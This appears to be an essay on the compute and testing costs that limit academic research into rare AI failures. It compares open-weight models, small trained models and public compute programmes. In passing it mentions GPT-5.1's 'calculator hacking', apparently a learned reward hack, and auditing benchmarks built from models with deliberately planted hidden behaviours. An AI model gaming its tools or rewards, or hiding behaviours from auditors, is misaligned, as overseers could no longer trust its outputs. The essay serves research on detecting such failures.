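*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) reports a survey of language-processing researchers about the graphics processors (GPUs) they could use. Fifteen respondents (6.6%) had access to 85.6% of the roughly 11,200 GPUs reported, while 87.8% of respondents had access to only 9.7%, or about five each. Lack of computing power had prevented 57.4% of respondents from running some experiments, while 36.2% had no such problem.

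The survey is more than three years old and includes people in industry, and several people in one department may have counted the same machines, so it is only a rough guide to what universities have now. Even so, five GPUs are enough to pretrain a small model. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), which surveyed academics and then timed training on the kind of hardware they had, found that four GPUs could reproduce the one-billion-parameter Pythia model in 18 days. That is about 1,700 GPU-hours, close to the estimate above. Training ten seeds one after another would occupy the four GPUs for about half a year.

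A doctoral student could do that, though it would be a serious commitment. Training the six models of each kind needed to detect a tenfold effect would take seven months. Detecting a twofold effect would require more than 40 of each and take over four years.

### Testing has become expensive too

Training ten models is only useful if somebody can afford to test them. Testing is fairly cheap when the models are small and their answers are short. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so 100 million answers of 300 tokens each from a one-billion-parameter model need about 3% of the computation used to train it. If an 8-billion-parameter model judges the answers, reading 400 tokens for each, that adds about 36% of the training computation. Testing's share of the cost will be higher than these percentages, because chips work less efficiently when they generate text than when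 they train.

Repeated sampling can be affordable. The 50 million samples for *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* took about 2,700 processor-hours, which would cost $4,000 to $8,000 at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 a run. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes three million runs without a failure, which would cost $5.5 million at that price. Estimating such a rate to within 10% would take 100 million runs and cost $184 million, more than a third of the estimated cost of training Grok 4.

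Prices differ widely between models, and benchmark tasks tend to be shorter than the work people now give to agents, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. But a group that can't pay for millions of agent runs needs a rare-event method. The methods that have been checked on the rarest behaviour need the model's weights, so the cost of testing makes access to the weights more valuable.

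### What the substitutes can answer

Researchers who can't repeat a frontier run work with something smaller or already finished.

Open-weight models are the most capable models whose internals outsiders can examine. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities as of October 2026. The best open models that fit on a single consumer GPU trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch's review of its 2025 work. An analyst who has the weights can develop and check estimators of rare failures, or fine-tune several copies to study the effects of a late stage of training.

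A method that works on an open model is likely to work on a closed one of similar design, if the developer lets researchers try it. A failure rate measured on one model is less likely to hold for another. For example, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 presumably depended on the tools and rewards OpenAI used, and another company's model may never have learned it, even if the two are similarly capable. Researchers also can't use an open-weight model to determine whether a data source caused a failure if the developer keeps the data secret.

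Fully open models, such as Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in late 2025, remove that obstacle. An analyst who suspects a set of documents can look up when they first appeared in training, then resume from the last checkpoint before that point and leave them out. If the documents appear only in the last tenth of training, the experiment costs about a tenth of a full run. For a 32-billion-parameter model, that is around $260,000 on the assumptions above, so the experiment would need a large research grant rather than a corporate budget.

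How far the answer applies to frontier models depends partly on how closely the open model matches them. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, states that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B achieves results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. "Comparable" is generous for at least one benchmark, the mathematics competition AIME 2025. In the chapter's chart, OLMo scored 78.1% and the other models scored between 91.3% and 95.7%, so OLMo made at least two and a half times as many mistakes. It still reasons well enough for researchers to study kinds of failure that the Pythia models cannot show.

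Training small models from scratch gives the clearest evidence about the effects of training data, because the researcher decides what goes in. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about potentially dangerous biology out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, and filtering did not appear to reduce unrelated abilities. The models could still use dangerous information if a prompt supplied it.

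That is strong evidence that removing data can remove knowledge at this scale, and querying a finished model could not have provided it. The result may not hold for larger models, which are better at inferring missing knowledge from what remains and often have tools that can look up what the filter removed. The study also measured knowledge, which is quite different from a tendency that appears once in a million answers.

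Van der Wal and colleagues found that the models' internal representations developed similarly at every size they tested, which suggests that researchers can use small models to predict something about larger ones. But their largest model took about 7 × 10²⁰ operations to train, while Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 700,000 times as many. A trend that holds from 14 million to 410 million parameters might not hold for models as large as Grok 4.

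Researchers can use models with planted behaviours, such as the 56 in AuditBench, to test whether an auditing method finds what they know is hidden. They can't use these models to measure how often ordinary training produces such behaviour, because it was planted deliberately. A method that fails on planted behaviour will probably struggle with behaviour that arises naturally, but success is weaker evidence of how it will perform there.

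Public computing programmes can support some of this work. In the United States, the National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024, which gives researchers time on government machines and on computing that companies donate. Researchers could reasonably request the 20,000 chip-hours needed for ten seeds of a small model from such a programme. Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours would occupy 10,000 H100s for almost three years. Public computing can therefore make seed studies and data experiments possible for many researchers outside the few groups that own large clusters, but no realistic public budget would cover training a second copy of a frontier model.

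### How concentrated is the research?

Companies produced over 90% of notable models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, and several of the most resource-intensive, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were released without training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times. Companies' spending has also grown further beyond what a university could match. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

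Counting models is a poor way to measure discoveries, though, because many findings about rare behaviour needed no training run. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed data that other groups had collected, Gao and colleagues audited commercial endpoints very cheaply, and Angell and colleagues worked with small open models. In the 2023 survey, only 34.3% of respondents often or always thought that more computing power would make their work more valuable, and 31.4% rarely or never thought so.

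Both observations are right, but they apply to different questions. Outsiders can invent estimators, expose faulty measurements and study causes in small models about as well as anyone, and sometimes better, because they have no product to protect. Only the developers can test whether a particular ingredient of a frontier model caused its failures. The respondents who saw little need for more computing power may also have chosen questions that suited the computing power they had, as some of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees did when they dropped projects because they lacked a suitable model.

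Even developers rarely have more than one finished model of each kind, but they have many smaller ones. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in an interview quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that experiments are essential before a company commits to a long and costly pretraining run. Some of the models trained in these experiments presumably differ in only one data source or training setting, which is what a causal study needs. The company has already paid to train them, so it would pay only for the tests if it measured their rare failures.
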